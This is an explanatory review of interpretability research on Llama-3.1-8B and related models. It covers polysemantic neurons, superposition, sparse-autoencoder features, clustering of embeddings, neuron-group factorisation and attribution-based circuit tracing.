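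Bricken and colleagues found another cause, which follows from how language models learn. A simple example is a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
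- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours neurons with two meanings because they give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues tried to build language models whose neurons each had one meaning by forcing very few to be active at a time, but they gave up partly for this reason.

Superposition could also occur in one part of a model but not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not among the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the resulting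 errors would probably not be worthwhile. In addition, a method that divides a model's weights into components has found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

Other researchers still assume that neurons are polysemantic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) starts from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that vary with context.

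### The "John" neuron

Nearly all the evidence for polysemantic neurons concerned the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron can add only its one output vector, scaled by a positive or negative amount. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares this vector to a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, except that the timing and amount of the neuron's addition depend on the context.

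The main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. By the usual test, the neuron is polysemantic because the two subjects are unrelated, even though it promotes the same token for both.

The neuron does this with a negative activation. Its gate is open (g·x is positive) only when the up factor u·x is negative, so whenever the neuron is strongly active, it subtracts its output vector d. This raises the score of "John" because −d points towards that word. The activation is positive only when g·x and u·x are both negative. The gate is then almost closed, so the neuron pushes only weakly away from "John".

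In a ranking of the vocabulary by similarity to d, the entries that reveal this neuron's purpose are at the bottom. The passages that activate the neuron are no more helpful, and Transluce's automated description of them does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. If that figure holds generally, much of the apparent mixing of concepts came from neurons writing the same thing in many different contexts.

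This result only concerns whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron that pushes towards one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative wouldn't count as mixing them. A second concept could also go undetected in the part of a vector that the J-lens can't express in words. The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, so a few badly mixed neurons that are seldom active would hardly affect it.

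It is also unclear whether "John" is a concept, since the J-lens gives the same reading for the evangelist as for the password tool. A search for neurons about Gospel authors could easily return neuron 2,760, and ablating it might well damage an answer about the Gospels, yet the neuron would be no more about the Gospels than about passwords. Similarly, a neuron that writes "Bush" might do so for two presidents, a singer and a garden plant, and a researcher who tested it only on presidents would miss the singer and the plant.

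In their second study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such neurons are useful for picking out texts on a subject. They chose neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they write, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This performance would be hard to explain if most of the chosen neurons responded to arbitrary mixtures of topics.

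### Does an output vector keep its meaning from layer to layer?

Critics of neuron-level analysis also objected that the way a model represents a concept seems to change between layers. If the vector for "president" in layer 8 means something else in layer 20, then comparing the output vectors of neurons in different layers is pointless, and a group of "president" neurons spread across several layers has no common direction.

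Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' output vectors to other layers. If a vector means the same thing in both layers, adding it to the new one should push the model towards the same concept. They found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The architecture makes this plausible because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a vector that one layer writes is still part of the total several layers later unless something has cancelled it. It is harder to reconcile with the poor results of projecting directly onto the vocabulary in early and middle layers. One explanation would be that most layers share a common code, which the last layers convert into words. A vector could then mean the same thing across the middle layers without resembling any word vector.

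The qualifications "roughly" and "most" matter especially for entity cells. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's entity cells are in the first six layers, where the model is still combining tokens into names, and a result that holds for most layers may not hold for these six.

### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, such a rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. If the model spread each concept over a great many neurons, removing the weakly active ones should have raised the loss more.

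Qwen3.6-35B-A3B differs from Llama 3 mainly in its expert layers. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Llama-3.1-8B is dense, so all 14,336 neurons in a layer process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router has already excluded most neurons for a given token before anyone removes the weak ones.

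A post of 28 November tests how much this matters. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest 37.9%, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in Qwen's experts. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

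| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The families tested don't include Llama. The two models closest in size to Llama-3.1-8B are the largest OLMo, which needed 105,000 neurons, and the largest Granite, which needed 170,000. If Llama-3.1-8B needed a number in that range, it would have to keep between 23% and 37% of its neurons on every token.

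inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% leaves something out. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, though ranking all of them together brings the share needed down to 12%.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons appeared to respond to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

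The result counts against the idea that a model spreads each concept thinly over most of a layer. In a compatible result from January 2026, Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as the features learned by sparse autoencoders. But even a very low share of neurons in use would not show that neurons have single meanings, because a model could use 320 neurons on one token and reuse all of them for something unrelated on the next.

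### One job, or several?

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's meanings by grouping the occasions when it is strongly active. They grouped occasions together if similar earlier neurons drove it and later neurons used its output in similar ways, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. It isn't obvious whether this neuron mixes unrelated things, because Colorado has tornadoes and the words "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

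They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. A judge model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. When the team removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, this reversed 73% of the damage that such a method could reverse, counting only strong activations. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

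The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out about 51, of which only one would strongly activate the neuron. Random passages are also unlikely to be near misses, a weakness that Transluce's scoring shares. The simulation is a harder test because it has to get the activation strength right at each token, and in that test more than a quarter of the recoverable damage remained.

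All of this applies mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% for each neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

#### Cammarata's hypothesis

Their colleague Cammarata goes further in an essay presented as "a working hypothesis". Cammarata helped write the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now thinks the field, including its pioneers, misread the evidence. Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of Inception v1 to flaws in its architecture. In a model with ordinary improvements to that architecture, but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

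According to the essay, most of the remaining polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the end result.

When a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated concepts will share neurons, while Cammarata predicts that neurons will represent coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has one for each kind. Cammarata reports seeing this in image models over a 300-fold range of sizes. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, also highlights the findings in Cammarata's essay that layers cut down to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable and that sparse autoencoders mostly rediscovered existing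 neurons.

For language models, the essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The essay counts each neuron twice, once for positive and once for negative activations, and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single concept. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Whether to count these as one concept or three is a matter of choice, and the person who chose also proposed the hypothesis. inneratom-ai has announced an independent labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

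Some published evidence suggests otherwise. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that combinations of neurons, found by a standard statistical method, gave more complete and more understandable explanations of AlexNet than single neurons did. AlexNet is an image network even older than Inception v1, so Cammarata could reply that one would expect a mess in such an old architecture.

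A different criticism applies to both Goodfire's essay and its study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that neurons may look clean on ordinary text but behave differently on unusual input, and asks which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying nonsense, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, system prompts, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.

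#### Five meanings per neuron in Llama

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the only study here that counts meanings in Llama itself, reports a much less tidy result. It uses a series of language-model agents to separate each neuron's meanings. The first agent reads the passages that most activate the neuron and lists every plausible cause. A second splits the list into separate conditions, and a third groups conditions that mean nearly the same thing, with each group counted as one meaning. A last agent rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, checking each time how well it predicts the activations.

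In the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that the team examined, neurons had 4.5 to 5.5 meanings on average. The same procedure gave averages of 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3-4B. The descriptions of Llama's neurons also fitted worst, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 after the rewriting, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for Gemma and 0.56 to 0.59 for Qwen.

The absolute numbers probably overstate how mixed the neurons are. The first agent has instructions to keep every cue, so the procedure tends to split meanings, and related topics such as "elections" and "heads of state" could count as two groups. The team gives no figure for a neuron known to have just one meaning, so we can't tell how many meanings the agents would find in one. *NeuronScope* also examines only the passages that activate a neuron, and would presumably give the "John" neuron at least two meanings.

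The gap between the models is harder to dismiss because all three went through the same procedure. It also fits the results for entity cells, where single neurons could supply the model with a name far more often in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Both of Goodfire's language-model figures come from Qwen. If Qwen's neurons mix unrelated concepts less than other models' neurons do, a share like 90% may be too high for Llama. Only running Goodfire's tests on Llama would settle this.

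The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that researchers use at least five criteria for a unit with a single meaning: it responds to a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, a short description covers its behaviour, it plays one causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, doesn't respond to a coherent set of inputs, but on the evidence of two prompts it does play one causal role.

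One could apply both kinds of test to the same Llama neurons. *NeuronScope* presents neuron 2,941 in layer 5 as an example of a neuron whose meanings form clearly separate groups. If its output pushes the model towards the same few words in every group, the neuron serves the same function in several situations. If the output serves different functions across the groups, for instance because later neurons use it differently in each, the neuron is polysemantic in the sense that first worried researchers.

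## Do concepts form clusters when embeddings, activations or learned features are grouped?

The searches described so far start from a concept the researcher chose. In clustering, an algorithm receives only a list of vectors and groups the similar ones, and the researcher then checks whether the groups match any concept. If the vectors for presidents end up in one group, that grouping can't be a product of the researcher's labels.

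### How to score a clustering

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, takes a set of vectors and a number of clusters, k. It picks k starting centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until no vector changes cluster. Suppose four words have the positions 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The first round puts the word at 1 in one cluster and the other three words in the second, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The word at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it changes cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and no word changes cluster after that.

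k-means returns k clusters even from random vectors, so its output means little until one compares it with known categories, and the comparison has to allow for luck. Adjusted mutual information, or AMI, does this. Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits that a word's cluster reveals about its category. AMI subtracts the average MI of random clusters of the same sizes:

AMI = (MI − chance MI) / (maximum MI − chance MI)

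There are 70 ways to split four presidents and four cities into a first and a second cluster of four. The mutual information (MI) between cluster and category, averaged over these splits, is 0.115 bits.

| Presidents in the first cluster | MI in bits | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.13 |

A clustering that gets six of the eight words right scores only 0.08, because a random split does at least that well almost half the time.

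### Clusters among the token embeddings

The easiest vectors to cluster are the token embeddings, which are the starting values of each token's residual stream. These vectors are themselves weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of these weights for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, or 525 million in all, about 6.5% of the model. Each token therefore has its own group of weights, but one token can refer to several concepts. For example, "Lincoln" has the same embedding whether it means the president, the city in Nebraska or the car.

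Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, looked for groups in the embeddings of Llama 3 and several other models. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and gave each link a weight,

weight = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance between the two tokens, ρ is the distance to the token's nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts for how crowded the region is. An algorithm called Louvain then looked for communities, sets of tokens with more link weight among themselves than a random network would have. Louvain doesn't need to know the number of communities in advance, but the result depends heavily on how many neighbours each token has:

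| Neighbours per token | Communities in Llama 3 | Average tokens in each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 18,322 |
| 75 | 23 | 5,576 |
| 50 | 844 | 152 |
| 25 | 6,044 | 21 |
| 12 | 18,644 | 7 |
| 6 | 32,535 | 4 |

The number of clusters in Llama's vocabulary depends on the clustering settings. Khatir and colleagues found groups such as names of people and places, adverbs, and number symbols at the coarsest settings. Finer settings separated personal names from place names and divided places by country. The groups followed the form of words more closely at the finest settings.

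Their detailed scores come from Albert, a small relative of BERT. They checked its communities of names and places against outside databases and found an average precision of 0.81 with 75 neighbours. The tokens for years between 1816 and 2021 were also mostly in order, with 86% passing a strict test of whether a year lay between its two neighbours. Both results show which tokens resemble each other but not whether the model uses the groups, although the team also reports evidence that altering clusters can reduce ethnic bias in a model's output.

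### Do the clusters match human categories?

In a larger comparison, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. The items came from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category. The team ran k-means on the items' vectors in more than 40 models, including Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and set k to the number of human categories.

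They report that every model beat chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for the token embeddings. When they instead put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and clustered the vectors inside the model, the average across models was about 0.55, using each model's best layer. Model size made little difference, and a version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word, did about as well as modern models. Such categories may therefore come from simple statistics about which words occur near each other.

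The figures for Llama don't fit this account. In the paper's list of embedding scores by model, the Llama models have AMI values of roughly 0 to 0.07, hardly better than chance. No model exceeds 0.29, so these values can't average 0.45. Some of the columns are probably mislabelled, because the one for normalised mutual information, a related score, contains negative numbers, which are impossible for that score. But no Llama value in any column comes near 0.45. Llama also splits each item into 2.2 tokens on average, compared with 1.65 for BERT, and averaging the vectors of word fragments could blur a category, but Shani and colleagues found no link between token counts and their results. The study is better evidence for clusters in language models generally than in Llama's embeddings.

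The clusters also lack the internal structure of human categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The team tested for this gradation in the models by correlating human typicality ratings with the similarity between each item's embedding and that of its category name. The correlations on the three datasets were 0.00, 0.11 and 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B; 0.12, 0.16 and 0.16 for the 70-billion-parameter version; and 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2Vec. The internal layers that best separated the categories tended to match the human ratings even less well than the embeddings did.

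Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do, because the models' clusters are tighter for the amount of information they preserve. This comparison favours the models because k-means is designed to produce tight clusters from the same vectors the team uses to measure tightness, while the human categories were not fitted to those vectors.

None of the 34 categories is about presidents or actors. Each vector in these studies also belongs to exactly one cluster, which is a poor fit for Ronald Reagan because he was both a president and an actor.

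### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a vector as a sum of several directions, so a vector can belong to more than one group. The vector for "Reagan", for example, could include both a president direction and an actor direction.

An SAE is a small network with two tables of weights, and Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, set out how the common version works. The encoder turns a residual stream vector x into a much longer list of activations a, one per feature, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

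a = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a·W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold, which training sets for each feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream, and a feature consists of such a direction together with the rule for when it is active. Training adjusts both tables to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

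The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises each active feature. If λ is 2, activating one more feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2. The formula has no term for concepts, so features that people can name are a by-product of describing many texts with few directions at a time.

Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, includes one for the residual stream after layer 24 with 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the stream. Its two weight matrices contain about 268 million weights, all separate from Llama's own. A "presidents feature" is therefore a direction in which Llama's activations vary, not a group of Llama's weights. Finding the neurons that write in that direction takes a further step.

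### A map of Llama's features

One can also cluster the features themselves. For *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), Goodfire trained an SAE on an intermediate layer of that model, using chat conversations, and mapped its features with UMAP, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The map had a cluster of biomedical features, several for physics and for programming, and a detailed one for sounds and letters. Features for placeholder names, citations and name prefixes also appeared together.

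Goodfire chose these clusters as interesting examples and gave no agreement score like AMI, so the map doesn't show how much of the feature space is organised by subject. UMAP also loses information when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two, which is why Khatir and colleagues used its link weights but searched for communities in the original space. Some of the map's structure is unrelated to subject. Features for formatting tokens and for the knowledge cutoff date, which appears in every chat, formed small clusters away from the rest, perhaps because their vectors are unusually long or because the model has memorised the repeated text.

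The company also had not checked whether neighbouring features have distinct effects. It did test single features by turning them up while the model answered a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. With a feature for talking like a pirate, the style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. At 1, many of the facts were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were, but the language model that graded the answers still gave a high score. So turning up a feature can produce the effect its label describes and also introduce factual errors.

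### Two labels: "US Presidents" and "actors or public figures"

The website Neuronpedia publishes a page for each feature of many public SAEs. Two of its pages on Llama-3.1-8B have labels that match the concepts people most often ask about, but both show "No Known Activations" where the passages that activate the feature normally appear. The pages still give the label, the output words that the feature's direction most promotes or suppresses, and how often the feature is active.

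One feature is labeled "US Presidents", and a longer description on the same page broadens this to prominent political figures, especially presidents. The words the feature promotes most include ".client", "installs", "orElse", "mapView" and "irreversible", most of which are fragments of code. The most promoted word has a score of 0.08 and the most suppressed has a score of −0.07. Neither the promoted words nor the suppressed words share a theme, and one would expect similar results from a random direction. The feature is active on 0.009% of tokens, or about one in 11,000, which is rare enough for a narrow subject but doesn't indicate which one.

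The output words don't support the label, so the only evidence for it is passages that readers of the page can't inspect. The label could still be correct, because a feature, like a neuron, can respond to one thing and promote another.

The other feature, number 6,649 in layer 24, has the label "various names and references related to individuals, likely actors or public figures", which GPT-4o-mini wrote from examples of tokens and their activations. Its output words do share a theme, but the theme is German rather than acting. The top ten on Neuronpedia include the letter "ß", "mann", "emann", "igkeit", "Dipl" and "GmbH". The first four are common in German words and surnames, "Dipl" begins the title of a German degree, and a GmbH is a German limited company. The strongest score is 0.22, nearly three times that of the presidents feature.

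This feature may therefore respond to German names, or to places where a German word or name is about to continue. The label "likely actors" would still be reasonable if many of the names shown to the labelling model belonged to people in film. Four short texts would test this: one about Dustin Hoffman, one about Denzel Washington, one about a plumber named Hoffmann and one about a firm called Hoffmann GmbH. A feature for actors should be active on the first two, and a feature for German names on all but the one about Washington.

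### Features for names the model knows

Ferrando and colleagues collected much better evidence for a pair of features, and what these features group together is not a subject at all. The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For every SAE feature, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

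separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

Swapping the two shares gives the score for unknown names. To find features that work for all four types of entity, the team ranked features by their lowest score across the types.

Most of the study concerns Google's Gemma 2 models. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "San Francisco". Another is active on unknown names, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented player Wilson Brown. When the team turned up the unknown-name feature in the chat version, the model declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and it could also refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Turning up the known-name feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown.

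The team repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope. The best features were again in the middle layers and worked across all four types. For 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, Llama's unknown-name feature was active on 76% of titles and its known-name feature on 13.4%. Turning up the unknown-name feature increased refusals, and removing its direction from the weights that write to the residual stream reduced them. Turning up the known-name feature was expected to reduce refusals but did not.

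In Llama, the features' correlations with token predictability were only 0.003 and 0.047. This counts against the simpler explanation that they track how predictable a word is, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess. However, the unknown-name feature was active on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, so it probably responds to more than unfamiliar names.

The SAE learned these features without labels, but the researchers needed labels to find them among the others. A search for athlete or city features would probably have missed them, since they are active on only some athletes and some cities.

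### Sets of neurons that are active together

SAE features leave open which of Llama's own neurons produce them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, avoid the problem by building each feature directly out of neurons. They record the activations of every neuron in one MLP layer on n tokens and arrange them in a table A with a row per neuron and a column per token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, or SNMF, approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

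A ≈ Z·Y

Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, a list of how much each neuron contributes to it. Y contains the amount of each feature on each token. The entries of Z may be negative, as Llama's activations can be, but the entries of Y may not, so features can only be added together. The algorithm starts from random numbers, improves Z with Y fixed, then Y with Z fixed, and repeats. At each step, it keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each feature, which in Llama-3.1-8B leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons.

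In a layer with three neurons, a weekday feature might add (2, −1, 0) to the activations and a deadline feature (0, 1, 3). A token about a Friday deadline then produces the sum, (2, 0, 3). Neuron 2 takes part in both features, but their contributions cancel, so a search that examined neurons one at a time would miss its connection to this token.

For their main tests, Shafran and colleagues used just 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, and 100 to 400 features per layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found features for the word "resonate", for implementing or establishing something, and for historical documents, among others. A language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. The detection score is the logarithm of the feature's average match with the fitting sentences divided by its average match with the others, so zero means no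 difference. More than three quarters of the features scored above zero. The average scores were 2.99 in layer 0, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in layer 31. If the logarithms are natural, these correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2, 10 and 1.6.

To test what the features cause, the team amplified one feature while the model continued "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and the team combined the two ratings into one score. SNMF beat the Llama Scope SAEs in every layer tested and often matched directions the team had built from labelled sentences. Scores were still low, with the best layer averaging 0.45 out of 2 even though the team kept the best of 14 settings for each feature. In later layers, the descriptions also came from the words that a feature promotes when projected onto the vocabulary, so the test partly checked whether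 amplifying those words produces text about them. This applies to every method compared, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

#### A shared core with individual additions

In the most suggestive result about groups, Shafran and colleagues found that GPT-2's features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and that each day also has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and slightly lowered the other six. Presidents could have the same arrangement, with a shared core plus a few neurons for Lincoln or Obama. This would explain why searching for one neuron per president, or for one set for all presidents, finds only some of the neurons involved.

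In Llama-3.1-8B, the team tested for such hierarchies more broadly. They applied SNMF to 873 sentences about things and their parts. Applying it again to the resulting features merged them into 93 broader "parent" features, each with at least two narrower "children". On average, 46% of the words that the children promoted most were also among those that the parent promoted most, compared with 5% for unrelated features, so the parents partly resemble their children in effect.

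The method's main limitation is scale. The team tried at most 500 features per layer, while the Llama Scope SAE has 32,768. The SAEs they trained on the same small dataset are also a weak comparison, since SAEs normally learn from far more text. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small tests but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

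### Dividing the weights themselves

SNMF groups neurons by their activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts that don't have to follow the boundaries between neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method. Earlier researchers had factorised the weights of image classifiers, but their methods didn't ensure that the parts were simple or that a network needed only a few of them at once.

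Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the current version, VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part detects one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Training pushes the parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given text. It also pushes the output to stay about the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed. To enforce this, an adversary searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

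If VPD found a part that the model needed only on text about presidents, that part would be the closest thing yet to a group of weights for presidents. But Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about 1/120 the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Their worked examples concern closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her", and they also hand-edited the part of the model that predicts emotions. Earlier methods had worked on toy models and, at most, a single layer of GPT-2 small.

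In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled their method to Qwen3-8B, a model of Llama's size. The method decomposes activations and weights together and ties each part of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. It is easier to scale because it needs to match the output of only the matrix under study. They used it to recover a well-known mechanism for predicting which of two names should complete a sentence, and to trace how weights turn one meaning into another. Neither team applied its method to Llama.

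### Does internal grouping predict what a model lists?

People asked to name as many animals as they can tend to name several farm animals, then several sea animals, and so on, and language models do the same. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) tests whether these runs are reflected in the activations of five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The study connects groups inside the models to their output, but its categories came from psychology, so it is not clustering in the strict sense.

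At each point in the model's list of animals, the team took the 25 concepts that the J-lens ranked highest and counted the animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. After "shark, dolphin", for example, they would count "whale" and "octopus". The fewer such animals remained, the more likely the model was to change category. In Llama-3.1-8B, this count predicted changes better than the total number of animals left in the category, so the J-lens ranking contained information that counting the animals already named would miss. The relationship was modest, with correlations of at most 0.31 in the middle layers, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation. The team left Llama-3.2-3B out of this part because it had no ready-made J-lens.

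The J-lens readings for category words such as "water" also rose before the model moved to that category. To test whether such readings matter, Leckie and colleagues added a category word's direction to the residual stream mid-run. This made every model they tested more likely to name an animal from that category next, with a success rate of up to 45% in Gemma-2-9B. Adding the average direction of the animals' own names worked up to 68% of the time, but this result is less informative, especially in late layers, where the added vector simply makes those names more likely. In most models, the category word had the strongest effect in the middle or later-middle layers, so it probably acts on something more general than the next word there.

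Finally, the team looked for a direction that signals a change of category, whichever category comes next. In Gemma-2-9B, pushing the residual stream along this direction raised the share of animals that began a new category from 29% to 70%, and pushing it the opposite way lowered the share to 7%. Llama-3.1-8B was harder to influence, particularly when the team tried to keep it within a category, and they could not explain why.

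## How much of an answer can be traced to a small set of neurons?

Researchers can also start from a model's answer and work backwards to the neurons that contributed to it, without first choosing a concept. For example, they can look for the neurons that made Llama continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". This is called circuit tracing, and a circuit is a set of linked components that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora and colleagues traced circuits made up of individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the model's behaviour those circuits could reproduce.

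### Dividing the credit among neurons

The direct method would be to ablate each neuron in turn and see how the answer changes. With 458,752 neurons at every token, that would take millions of runs. Attribution estimates the effects from one run or a few:

attribution = (a − a′) × sensitivity

Here, a is the neuron's activation on the text, a′ is its activation on a comparison text, and the sensitivity is how much the answer's score would change per unit of activation. For "The parents", the comparison text is "The parent", and the score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each unit of activation raises the score by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. Without a comparison text, a′ is zero, so the attribution is the activation times the sensitivity, or 0.6.

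A neuron can respond strongly to a concept and still have zero attribution. For example, if its activation is 8 but its output has no effect on the score, its sensitivity is zero, which makes its attribution zero. The neurons that Dai and colleagues selected in BERT by activation alone had almost as little effect, since silencing them hardly changed the answers.

The sensitivity itself can change as the activation changes, so measuring it at a single point can mislead. Integrated gradients, the method Dai and colleagues used, averages it over several steps between a′ and a. Arora and colleagues began with this method, using ten steps, and then switched to one called RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model and gave better circuits in almost every comparison. RelP runs the model normally on the text and then treats three quantities as constants, fixed at their values in that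 run:

- the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each step
- the attention pattern, meaning how much each token takes from each earlier token
- the curved part of SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1

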